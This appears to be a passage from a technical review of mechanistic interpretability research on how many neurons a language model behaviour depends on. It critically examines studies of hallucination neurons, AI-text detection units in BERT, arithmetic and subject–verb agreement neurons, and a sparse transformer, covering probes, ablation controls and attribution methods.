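Gao and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* (2025) that a very small set of MLP neurons both predicts and influences hallucination, in which a language model gives an answer the facts do not support. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. Each model has 348,160 MLP neurons, more than nine times as many as GPT-2 Small.

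They used 2,000 questions from each of three collections and sampled ten answers to each question. They labelled a question "faithful" if all ten answers were right and "hallucinated" if all ten were wrong, and dropped the rest. They measured each neuron's relative contribution to its layer's output, then trained an L1 probe on these values.

The table gives the number of neurons each probe kept and the probe's AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random hallucinated case above a random faithful one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

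| Questions | Gemma: neurons | Gemma: AUROC | MedGemma: neurons | MedGemma: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open (web questions) | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

Detection therefore replicates, although it is weak for NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues describe their results as stronger than the original ones, but this is hard to judge because they compare their AUROC with the original study's accuracy, and because dropping the questions with mixed answers made the two classes easier to separate. The labels also apply to whole questions, so a neuron that responds to obscure subjects or particular words could predict which questions the model gets wrong without helping to produce the wrong answers. The lexical overlap that Ait Hou and Hwa measured is an example of such a word-level cue.

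To test whether the selected neurons affected the model's answers, they multiplied the neurons' activations by 0 or by 2 and checked the answers to 500 new questions, with five random seeds. They compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers.

| Accuracy | Intact | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
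| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in Gemma (p < 0.001) and 0.9 in MedGemma (p = 0.026). Both drops are statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond the random baseline. The table does not support this well. Their significance test compares the suppressed model with the intact one and leaves out the random neurons. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, only 1 point less than zeroing the selected ones. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the selected neurons' effect, so the 0.9-point drop is not good evidence that the selected neurons are special.

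The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If these neurons caused hallucination, suppressing them should raise accuracy and doubling them should lower it, but accuracy fell in both models either way. This could be because the probe kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that are more active on faithful answers. We would also expect this result if both interventions simply disturbed the model a little. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether suppression harmed the model's general abilities.

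### Five checks on a selected set

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for researchers to run before saying they have localised a behaviour to a few neurons. For the second and fifth checks, they measure the overlap between two sets of neurons by dividing the number in both by the number in either. For the first three, they used a separate TriviaQA run that kept 10 neurons instead of 9, bringing the total to 22.

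| Check | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate each selected neuron with every unselected one | More than about 30% have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 | 19 of 22 (86%) |
| Repeat the selection on at least five random resamples of the training data | Average overlap below 0.7 | TriviaQA 0.47, BioASQ 0.69, NQ-Open 0.45 |
| Refit with an L2 penalty and take an equal number of top neurons | Fewer than half of the L1 neurons remain | TriviaQA 10%, BioASQ 25%, NQ-Open 0% |
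| Suppress the selected neurons and an equal number of random ones from the same layers | Similar effects | 2.4 points against 1.4 (TriviaQA) |
| Repeat the selection on other datasets and models | Overlap at or near zero | TriviaQA and BioASQ share 4 neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open 1, BioASQ and NQ-Open none |

An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means they share about six neurons. The selection is therefore far from random, but repeating the study with slightly different data would produce a noticeably different list. The results for L2 agree with the example of neurons A and B, where L1 selects one of the similar neurons and L2 spreads the weight across all of them.

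Two more comparisons would have made the first check more informative. Cavus and colleagues do not report how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7. If nearly all do, a high figure is a general property of these measurements. This is plausible because the measure expresses each neuron's contribution relative to its layer, and dividing many quantities by the same number can make them correlate. They also did not suppress the correlated neurons that the probe left out, although they suggest this as a stronger control. Two neurons with similar activations can have very different output vectors, so a correlation shows that the probe could have chosen another neuron but does not show that the other neuron would have the same effect on the model.

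Two random draws from 348,160 neurons would share four neurons with probability 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so chance is very unlikely to explain the overlaps between datasets. But random draws are a very weak standard, because any two L1 probes on the same model are likely to favour neurons that vary a lot. A more informative result is that the probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. The selections for these two datasets had no neurons in common, so the same information must be available from different neurons.

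Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared in the selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues did not remove it on its own, so it is still unclear whether it matters.

### When removing the selected units does nothing

If L1 keeps one neuron from each correlated group, removing the neurons it selects leaves the others in place. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) provide an example in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*. BERT is an older transformer that processes text but was not built to generate it. They ran human-written texts and texts from six language models through BERT, then trained probes on its activations to tell the two kinds of text apart.

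The "neurons" screened in the study are the 768 coordinates of the residual stream after each of BERT's 12 layers, 9,216 in all, at a special token that BERT places at the start of a text. The study did not examine the 36,864 neurons in BERT's MLP layers, the same number as in GPT-2 Small.

Depending on the data split and the language model, L1 kept between 53 and 92 units. Blicharz and Grunwald then took an L2 probe that reads all 9,216 units, replaced the selected units with their averages, and measured the change in accuracy. For five of the six language models, accuracy fell by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from zero. For Cohere's model, whose texts were the hardest to detect, accuracy fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for random units.

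Yet the selected units carry most of the information. A new probe given only the 45 to 62 most consistently selected units was 86.5 to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5 to 98.8% for the probe given every unit. The researchers also replaced the selected units' values in human-written texts with values from AI-written ones. This changed the classification to "AI" for 1.07 to 8.15% of the texts, at least ten times as often as replacing random units did in nearly every case. The researchers call the selected units sufficient on this basis, but more than 90% of the classifications did not change.

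These results describe the researchers' probe, and BERT's own computation may be different. Blicharz and Grunwald edited stored activations without rerunning BERT, so a change in layer 3 had no effect on layer 4. The choice of units also builds in some redundancy, because the residual stream is a running sum and a signal that enters early can appear in many of the twelve recorded copies.

They also tried a simpler screen, which scored each unit separately by AUROC and kept those above 0.7 or below 0.3 that passed a strict significance test. Most of the units it chose differed from the L1 selections, with an overlap of only 0.05 to 0.19. For texts by the language model MPT, the simpler screen kept 784 units, with an associated accuracy drop of 6.90 points, while L1 kept 61 units, with a drop of 0.05 points.

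Blicharz and Grunwald attribute these drops to keeping only the selected units, and conclude that L1's selections are better. However, the L1 figures are identical to their figures for removing the selected units. In another of their analyses, keeping only the selected units for GPT-4 causes a drop of about 2 points, not 0.03. The drops therefore seem to come from removing the selected units, which reverses the interpretation. The simpler screen selected whole groups of similar units, so removing them hurt the probe, while L1 left most of each group in place. Part of the difference must come from removing thirteen times as many units, and the paper has no control that removes that many random units. The pattern is also reversed for Cohere's model, where the drop is 0.28 points for the simpler screen's 38 units and 1.06 points for L1's 72.

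If this reading is right, L1 is a poor way to choose neurons for a test of necessity. It is designed to leave out neurons whose information the probe already gets from other neurons, and the neurons left out would keep a behaviour going after the chosen ones are removed.

### What random neurons can and cannot control for

Wilam compared selected neurons with many random sets of the same size in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 MLP neurons.

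For each Python construct, Wilam generated prompts that contain it and control prompts that contain the same word in another role. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two sets of prompts, divided by the usual spread of its activations at that kind of position in a program. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores (7,373 neurons) form the construct's carrier set. Generating the prompts a second time produced a carrier set for the `for` loop that had an overlap of 0.872 with the first, compared with 0.05 for random sets. This selection is far more stable than that of the hallucination neurons, but it is also much larger, and both rounds of prompts use the same basic code structures.

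Wilam then zeroed each carrier set at three stages of training and measured the loss at positions where Python's grammar determines the next token. This was possible for 16 constructs.

| Training tokens so far | Median extra loss compared with the average random set | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
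| 83.9 billion | 0.25 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 means that the probability of the correct token is about a third lower than after removing an average random set. Selectivity therefore helps to find neurons that matter, more so later in training. But even at the end, for half of the constructs, removing at least one random set did as much damage as removing the carriers.

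Wilam found that the standard deviation of the random sets' damage kept growing as he drew more sets, so it does not work as a unit for these effects. Most random sets do little damage, but a few include neurons that the model depends on. For example, suppose removing either of two neurons does little damage, but removing both does a lot. A random 5% of neurons includes both about once in 400 draws. The first 100 random sets will probably miss the pair, and the estimated spread will jump when a later set includes it. Counting how many random sets do more damage than the selected set avoids this problem.

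Counting requires many random sets, however. If a selected set does more damage than all R random ones, the p-value is 1/(R + 1). With 16 constructs, the strictest correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below 0.05/16, or 0.0031. The lowest possible p-value with 200 random sets is 0.0050, so no construct could pass, while 320 sets are just enough.

Wilam also found that the for loop's carriers are concentrated among neurons that carry many other constructs. Removing these neurons may do more damage than removing random ones, whether or not they have a particular role in for loops. The carriers of a different construct would be a more demanding control than random neurons. More damage also doesn't always indicate a better selection. When Wilam measured each neuron's ordinary spread over all positions together, removing the selected neurons did even more damage, with a median extra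 loss of 0.73 instead of 0.40. He attributes this to neurons whose activations are large only because of the position in the program, and whose removal does more damage because those activations are large.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, shows that controls from the same layer can be too harsh. Xu studied attention heads rather than neurons, in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. The study selected heads that attend to the positions relevant to a task, removed the top five, and compared the result with removing ten random sets of heads from the same layers. When Pythia 1B had to name a year later than a given one, removing the five selected heads lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points, while removing random heads did not lower it. When OLMo 1B had to continue sequences such as the days of the week, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy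 by 80.5 points, but removing random heads lowered it by 57.5 on average. The selected heads were all in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads is destructive.

Some selective heads hurt performance on the task, so a researcher can't assume that a selective head supports it. In one test, Pythia 1B read which cities two people live in and then had to complete a sentence about one of them. Removing the five most selective heads raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them also helped. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text, and Xu thinks this interfered with the answer.

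### Selecting by effect on rare tokens

Another option is to select neurons by their effect on one kind of input rather than by their activity. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) removed neurons one at a time from the last MLP layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the change in loss on rare tokens. When they ranked the neurons by this change, about 1% lay above the smooth curve formed by the next group. In GPT-2 Large, this would be about 50 of the layer's 5,120 neurons. No such group appeared for common tokens.

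The score is the average absolute change in loss from removing a neuron. A neuron whose removal lowers the loss on half of the tokens and raises it equally on the other half could therefore score highly, even though its net effect is zero. Using absolute values keeps opposite effects from cancelling out, but it means that the top 1% of neurons are influential on rare tokens and not necessarily useful for predicting them.

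Liu and colleagues call the mechanism distributed because they found no separate modules among these neurons. They measured modularity, which is high when neurons form groups that share more information within the group than with other neurons. Modularity was higher for the selected neurons than for random ones in all five models they tested (0.27 to 0.39 against 0.15 to 0.19), but the difference was significant in only one. This is weak evidence against modules, because all five differences are in the direction that modules would produce. Even without modules, an effect in which 1% of a layer's neurons stand out is less evenly spread than it would be in a dense population.

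### What selectivity screens are good for

Selectivity screens are good at finding information. Blicharz and Grunwald selected units using texts from four families of language models and tested a probe on texts from a held-out fifth family. With 91 to 125 units, at most 1.4% of the total, the probe was 76.3 to 93.7% accurate. Someone who wants to detect AI-written text or likely hallucinations can use such a probe without knowing whether the model relies on the same units. Nor does it matter for detection that L1 selection kept one unit and dropped its near-duplicate.

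The screens also take little compute. Blicharz and Grunwald spent about half an hour running the texts through BERT, then did the rest of their analysis from the stored activations. The whole study took seven to eight hours on a laptop.

A quick screen can make the slower causal tests more sensitive. If it reduces GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons to 100 candidates, the researcher has to remove only those 100 and correct for only 100 tests. Each removal then needs about 40% fewer texts to detect an effect of the same size. The removals must use new texts, so that scores that were high by chance in the screen do not bias the results. The researcher should also remove some neurons that the screen rejected, to estimate how many important ones it missed.

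## Removing and keeping groups of neurons

To find out more directly how many neurons a behaviour needs, we can rank the neurons, then remove or keep larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking. Damage scores for single neurons and lists of selective neurons don't give this number.

### Counting the neurons a behaviour uses

This procedure produces two curves, each plotting the score against k. For the faithfulness curve, the researcher keeps the k highest-ranked neurons and overwrites the rest. For the completeness curve, the researcher overwrites the top k and keeps the rest. The group is large enough once faithfulness is close to 1 and completeness is close to 0.

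The table shows where this happens in the four invented arrangements, in which neurons add 10 to the margin between "are" and "is". It assumes a perfect ranking.

| Arrangement | Neurons to keep for a faithfulness of 0.9 | Neurons to remove for a completeness of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck neuron (1 × 10) | 1 | 1 |
| Small set (5 × 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Dense population (500 × 0.02) | 450 | 450 |
| Two redundant copies (either gives 10) | 1 | 2 |

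Both curves give the same number when contributions simply add up, but not for redundant copies.

A bad ranking makes the group look larger than necessary. If the researcher ranked the bottleneck neuron 300th, the mechanism would appear to contain 300 neurons on both curves. The result is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest adequate group. Faithfulness can also rise above 1, because some neurons suppress the behaviour. If helpful neurons add 8 to a margin and opposing ones subtract 3, the intact margin is 5. Keeping only the helpful ones gives a margin of 8, so faithfulness is 8/5, or 1.6.

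Another way to summarise the ranking is the effective number of contributors:

N_eff = (Σ|c_i|)² / Σc_i²

where c_i is the contribution of neuron i, such as its damage score. If N neurons contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, this gives exactly N. If the contributions are unequal, the largest ones dominate the result. Suppose one neuron contributes 0.5 and fifty others contribute 0.01 each. The contributions add up to 1 and their squares to 0.255, so N_eff is about 3.9. Someone who saw only this number would expect a group of about four neurons, although half of the effect comes from the fifty small contributors. It would be more informative to report that one neuron supplies 50% of the effect and that reaching 90% takes 41.

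Measurement noise causes the opposite error. Suppose one neuron in a layer of 3,072 contributes 1 and the others contribute nothing, but each of their measured scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The absolute values of these errors add up to about 24.5, which raises N_eff to nearly 500. For redundant copies that each have a damage score of zero, the formula gives 0/0.

### Ranking neurons by gradient

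Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), so ranking them by removing each one would be slow. Researchers therefore use attribution methods, which estimate every neuron's effect from gradients. The simplest method multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two inputs by the gradient of the behaviour score m with respect to that activation.

Estimating a neuron's effect as the gradient times the change in activation fails when the effect levels off. Suppose m = min(n, 1), and the neuron's activation n is 0 on the comparison input and 2 on the original one. The neuron raises m by 1, but the gradient at n = 2 is 0, so the estimate is 0. At n = 0 the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 2.

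Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two activations:

score_i = (n_i − n_i′) · average of ∂m/∂n_i along the path from n_i′ to n_i

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct value. Computing the score takes one backward pass through the model for each point on the path. Arora and colleagues used ten points.

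RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It replaces each curved function in the model with a straight line through the origin that gives the same output on the current input. It also treats the attention pattern and the normalisation scale as constants. In the example, the line has a slope of 1/2, so the score is again 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is exact here because the comparison activation is zero.

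RelP has a special rule for products, because a neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream. If the readings are 2 and 3, the output is 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives each a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12, twice the output. RelP halves the gradients, so each reading gets a score of 3 and the scores add up to the output.

Both methods score neurons separately in an intact network, so, like single removals, they can miss backup neurons. A backup neuron that is inactive on both inputs scores zero and ranks near the bottom. The completeness curve can reveal such a backup, because the behaviour will persist after the top-ranked group is removed.

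### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues drew these curves for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates, ranging from "The parents" to longer openings with another noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, each pair with one singular and one plural subject, and tested the resulting groups on 40 new pairs. They overwrote neurons with their average activations.

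The first ranking, by integrated gradients, produced the hundredfold difference in size between groups of neurons (measured before the down-projection matrix, W_out) and groups of coordinates of the MLP layer's output. The attribution scores help explain this difference. They varied more across neurons than across the other kinds of unit and had more extreme values, so a few top-ranked neurons account for more of the behaviour. The hundredfold difference also held in Gemma 2 2B, a model about a third of the size.

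Switching from integrated gradients to RelP made the groups needed for the same scores smaller still. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. The model was the same, so part of the apparent spread had come from integrated gradients ranking neurons less accurately.

Both scores are near perfect, which is evidence against redundancy. If neurons outside the group could replace those in it, the behaviour would have continued after the group was removed. This evidence applies only to these templates and to the MLP neurons, since the attention layers stayed active throughout.

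We can reasonably call the result either sparse or distributed. Two hundred neurons are only 0.04% of the model's total, and the true number may be lower, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two token positions as two units. But if the 200 neurons contributed equally, removing one would reduce the margin by only 0.5%, and a screen of single removals could easily miss all of them. We also don't know how the number changes with model size. The same share of GPT-2 Small would be 16 neurons, but a smaller model might need as many as Llama, or more.

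The contributions are probably unequal, judging by another task in the same study. Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each had an attribution score of at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest logits. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed relevant and sorted them into six clusters, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any cluster except "state" changed the model's top answer.

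They then took the highest-scoring neuron from the "say a capital" cluster and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Scaling a single neuron can therefore be enough to change the answer, even when hundreds of others contribute to it.

### The 28 addition neurons

A smaller group appears in a study of addition in the same model. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, chose neurons by where they write in the residual stream. They first looked for a small set of directions that carries the answer. To find it, they trained the directions so that copying the stream's values along them from one prompt to another would also transfer the answer. For each neuron in layer 18, where the model combines the two numbers, they then calculated

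ω_i = length of the part of w_i that lies within these directions / length of w_i

and kept the 28 neurons with ω above 0.4. With 16 directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random output vector would have an ω of about 0.06.

The intact model gets 95% of the additions right. Setting the 28 neurons, which make up 0.2% of layer 18, to zero reduces this to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduces it only to 86%. The 28 neurons therefore account for most of the layer's contribution to this task. The tests do not show that they are sufficient for addition by themselves, because all the other layers stayed intact. The selection does not depend on gradients for individual neurons, but it favours neurons that have an effect, because the researchers had trained the directions to control the answer.

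The neurons form clusters like those in the small network that adds modulo 113. Each cluster has its own period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100), and its neurons together produce a vector whose angle encodes the sum modulo that period. But the clusters here average fewer than five neurons, compared with about 87 in the small network, possibly because a Llama neuron can multiply two readings, which makes it easier to combine the two numbers.

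Even the smallest cluster has a recognisable function. One of its two neurons, which have period 2, responds to odd sums and the other to even sums. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two neurons on questions about months, some of the probability moved to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

The model also uses the same neurons for tasks other than plain addition. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February in later layers. All but one of the neurons that passed the threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among the 28. But the group is probably incomplete. Most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums in which both numbers were large, so the threshold may have excluded neurons with long periods.

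### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each implement a simple rule and no single algorithm produces the answer. One neuron might promote results between 80 and 90, and another might promote results that end in 3. Neither neuron alone determines the answer to 47 + 36, but together they favour 83. Other neurons respond to inputs within a certain range, to a pattern of digits or to two equal numbers.

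This account overlaps with the one based on periods, since a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 3 follows a simple rule and also has a period of 10. The accounts differ more in how they describe the neurons as a group. Feucht and colleagues find organised clusters that each compute the sum on one cycle.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether arithmetic heuristic neurons carry over to other problem formats. They gave three Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they used gradients to find 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then re-ranked these by the effect of replacing each neuron's activation with its value from another problem. They looked only at later layers (16 and above in the 8-billion-parameter model) and at the last token before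 the answer.

They then took the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. In the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping only this shared group in the later layers almost restored the intact score for addition and subtraction when the group had about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. That is 0.7 to 3.5% of each layer, or 1,600 to 8,000 neurons over 16 layers. Scores for multiplication and division improved more gradually as the group grew. Removing the shared group quickly lowered the score, while removing an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

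These faithfulness scores are calculated more leniently than those for subject–verb agreement. A score of zero corresponds to a model with all its attention heads and MLP neurons overwritten, but the test leaves the attention heads and early layers running, so the neurons' scores also include what those parts contribute. The underlying measure is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the measure is 0.95 even though the model is wrong. The comparison with random neurons is therefore better evidence than the scores.

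Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from a shared mechanism in the wrong state rather than from a different mechanism for each format.

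The transfer shows that the shared neurons carry the answer in a form the model can use in either format, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the failures. The copied activations come from late in a run, after the model has computed the right answer, so they would also correct an error that began much earlier, such as attention retrieving the wrong number.

The neurons' roles are less consistent across the three formats than their influence is. Naganna and colleagues sorted the shared neurons into families of heuristics, and a neuron could belong to several. On average, only 30.6% belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, although partial agreement was much higher.

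### Groups that change from prompt to prompt

A group of neurons that controls a behaviour might still differ from prompt to prompt, or removing it might damage every other task just as much. Li and Subramani (2026) measured both in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

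For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they listed the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. A task's group consists of the neurons on at least half of its lists, and reuse is the average share of a prompt's list that belongs to this group. They then zeroed the group and calculated

necessity = (accuracy without random neurons − accuracy without the group) / intact accuracy

The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own group minus the average drop from removing the groups of the other five tasks. Li and Subramani repeated everything with whole attention heads and MLP layers, which they ranked by RelP and by EAP-IG, a version of integrated gradients that follows a path between the two inputs instead of between two activations.

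| Units | Ranking method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |

Removing a task's neurons therefore lowers accuracy on that task more than removing random neurons does, by about half of the intact accuracy. It also hurts the task much more than removing another task's neurons does. When the groups consist of whole heads and MLP layers, removing another task's group hurts a task about as much as removing its own. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, with even larger specificity gaps for neurons.

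The neuron groups are only relatively specific to their tasks, though. In Gemma 2 2B, removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on addition, the colour task and both sets of science questions by 26 to 31%. The random neurons matched the group in number, but Li and Subramani do not describe matching them by layer, so some of the measured necessity could be due to the layers the group's neurons are in.

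Two tasks also differed from the averages. Necessity was low for Boolean logic, where Gemma 2 2B was barely better than chance before any neurons were removed. Removing the group for indirect object identification didn't change accuracy. In GPT-2 Small, attention heads copy the name to the output in this task, so MLP neurons may matter less.

Li and Subramani conclude from the low reuse that groups of neurons are too fine-grained to characterise a task in general. But the low figure partly reflects the length of the lists. Gemma 2 2B has 239,616 neurons, and each prompt's list contains nearly 24,000 of them. If a task used the same 200 neurons on every prompt, and the rest of each list consisted of neurons whose negligible scores varied at random, reuse would be only 0.8%. Shorter lists reduce this problem, and reuse among neurons stayed far below reuse among heads and MLP layers even with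 lists of 1%.

A bag of heuristics would also produce low reuse. A neuron that promotes results ending in 3 is useful in about a tenth of addition problems, so it would never appear on half of the lists. The rule for forming the group would exclude it, along with every other neuron specific to particular digits, and keep neurons that respond to something all the prompts share. The model might still solve every problem by the same general method. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to be on 85% of the lists, the groups lost most of their members, and removing the smaller groups did much less damage.

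A group chosen from a single prompt has the opposite problem of being too specific to that prompt. For 47 + 36, it could include the neurons for "80 to 90" and "ends in 3", and removing them might well make the model answer incorrectly. The same neurons would contribute little to answering 12 + 9.

Templates limit the conclusion in a similar way. Arora and colleagues tested their groups of neurons on new sentences, but these followed the same template used to find the groups. Their near-perfect scores do not show whether the 200 neurons for "The secretaries near the cars" would also work for a question or a sentence with two subjects. The choice of comparison input matters too, because these attribution scores, like patching, miss any neuron that is equally active on both inputs.

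### Why a top-ranked group always shows an effect

Attribution methods rank neurons by their estimated effect on a behaviour. If the estimates are at all accurate, removing the highest-ranked neurons will impair that behaviour, whether or not those neurons form a distinct mechanism.

For example, suppose 10,000 neurons each change a margin by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Removing the 200 most helpful neurons lowers the margin by about 4.8, while removing 200 random ones typically changes it by only 0.14. The top group would easily pass a comparison with random neurons, even though no neuron has a special role.

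Removing the next 200 neurons as well lowers the margin by another 3.8, so there is no clear boundary between the group and the rest. If the mechanism really consisted of 200 neurons, removing the next 200 would have almost no effect. This is one reason to plot the whole curve instead of reporting a single group size.

Researchers can also test a group on new prompts. A group chosen on one prompt will work on that prompt but fail on others if its neurons' effects vary at random from prompt to prompt, whereas it will keep working if the effects are stable. Stable effects still don't show that the neurons do anything specific to the task. To test that, researchers can compare the damage from removing the group with the damage from removing another task's group, as Li and Subramani did.

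Repeating the selection with a different attribution method also helps. In Li and Subramani's study, EAP-IG and RelP produced groups of neurons that were about equally necessary on average. But the two groups for the same task had an overlap of only 0.16, which corresponds to sharing about 28% of their neurons if the groups were equal in size. A researcher who used only one method could have shown that its group was necessary and presented it as the mechanism, without learning that the other method selected mostly different neurons.

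## Replacing ordinary neurons with sparser units

The number of parts in a mechanism depends on the units we count. The network that adds modulo 113 uses 433 neurons but only five frequencies, so its mechanism is sparse in frequencies but not in neurons. Similarly, a language model behaviour that depends on hundreds of neurons might depend on only a few units of another kind.

We can make any single activation pattern look simple by rotating the axes until one of them points along the layer's entire activation vector, so that one unit accounts for everything. New units therefore reveal something about a mechanism only if the same units simplify the activations for many inputs and the model's computation depends on them. Some researchers look for such units by training a model whose own neurons or connections are sparse. Others break an ordinary model's activity or weights into sparser parts.

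### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. The residual stream has 256 entries and each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons. The layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · TopK(ReLU(W_in x))

where TopK keeps the eight largest activations at each token position and sets the other 8,184 to zero. A neuron is therefore active on about 0.1% of tokens on average. Because the layer's output is a sum of only eight vectors, a neuron that fired in unrelated contexts would often add the wrong vector, with only seven others to correct it. This gives training a reason to make each neuron specialise.

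Neurons in a TopK layer compete to stay active, unlike those in an ordinary MLP layer. If the layer keeps the eight strongest neurons and a researcher removes one of them before the TopK step, the ninth-strongest can take its place.

Sparsity has a cost, which Korznikov and colleagues measured by training 35 models of different widths and sparsities. The loss roughly followed the formula

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

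where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256 and K is the number of active neurons. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 without a higher loss requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide. A dense model (one without the TopK step) reached about the same loss as the main sparse model with only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many.

To measure how interpretable the neurons are, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the contexts that most strongly activated a neuron and asked it to describe the neuron. It then used the description to decide which of 20 new examples would activate the neuron. Half of the examples did, so guessing would give a score of 0.5. The table shows averages over 100 neurons per model.

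| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |

The dense model of equal width scores only slightly higher than the narrower one, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than from the extra neurons. Some of the sparse model's neurons have very specific roles. One responds to "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing", and another to mentions of loud noises.

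### Small circuits, and predictions that survive without them

Interpretable neurons could still work in large groups. To find out how many neurons a prediction needs, Korznikov and colleagues took 16 story fragments for which the model was confident of the next word. For each one, they ranked the neurons by their effect on the word's probability and searched for a small group, or circuit, that could reproduce the prediction with all other neurons at zero. Their scores are simple ratios of probabilities:

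Faithfulness = P(only the circuit kept) / P(intact)

Completeness = P(circuit removed) / P(intact)

For 15 of the 16 prompts, at most 50 of the model's 40,960 neurons were enough for a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median was 12. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons gives "eat" 96% of its original probability. It includes neurons for the words "for", "something" and "to", a neuron for a character's hunger, and later neurons that promote "eat" directly.

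Removing the circuit had very different effects on different prompts.

| Predicted word | Intact probability | Neurons in circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 98.3% | 11 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| table | 98.8% | 19 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| cry | 83.8% | 15 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| treasure | 91.7% | 12 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| read | 88.8% | 10 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| mirror | 99.9% | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

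For four of the 15 successful circuits, removing the circuit's neurons left more than half of the predicted word's probability. The most extreme case is the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the". Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but removing them leaves 90.5% of its probability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways.

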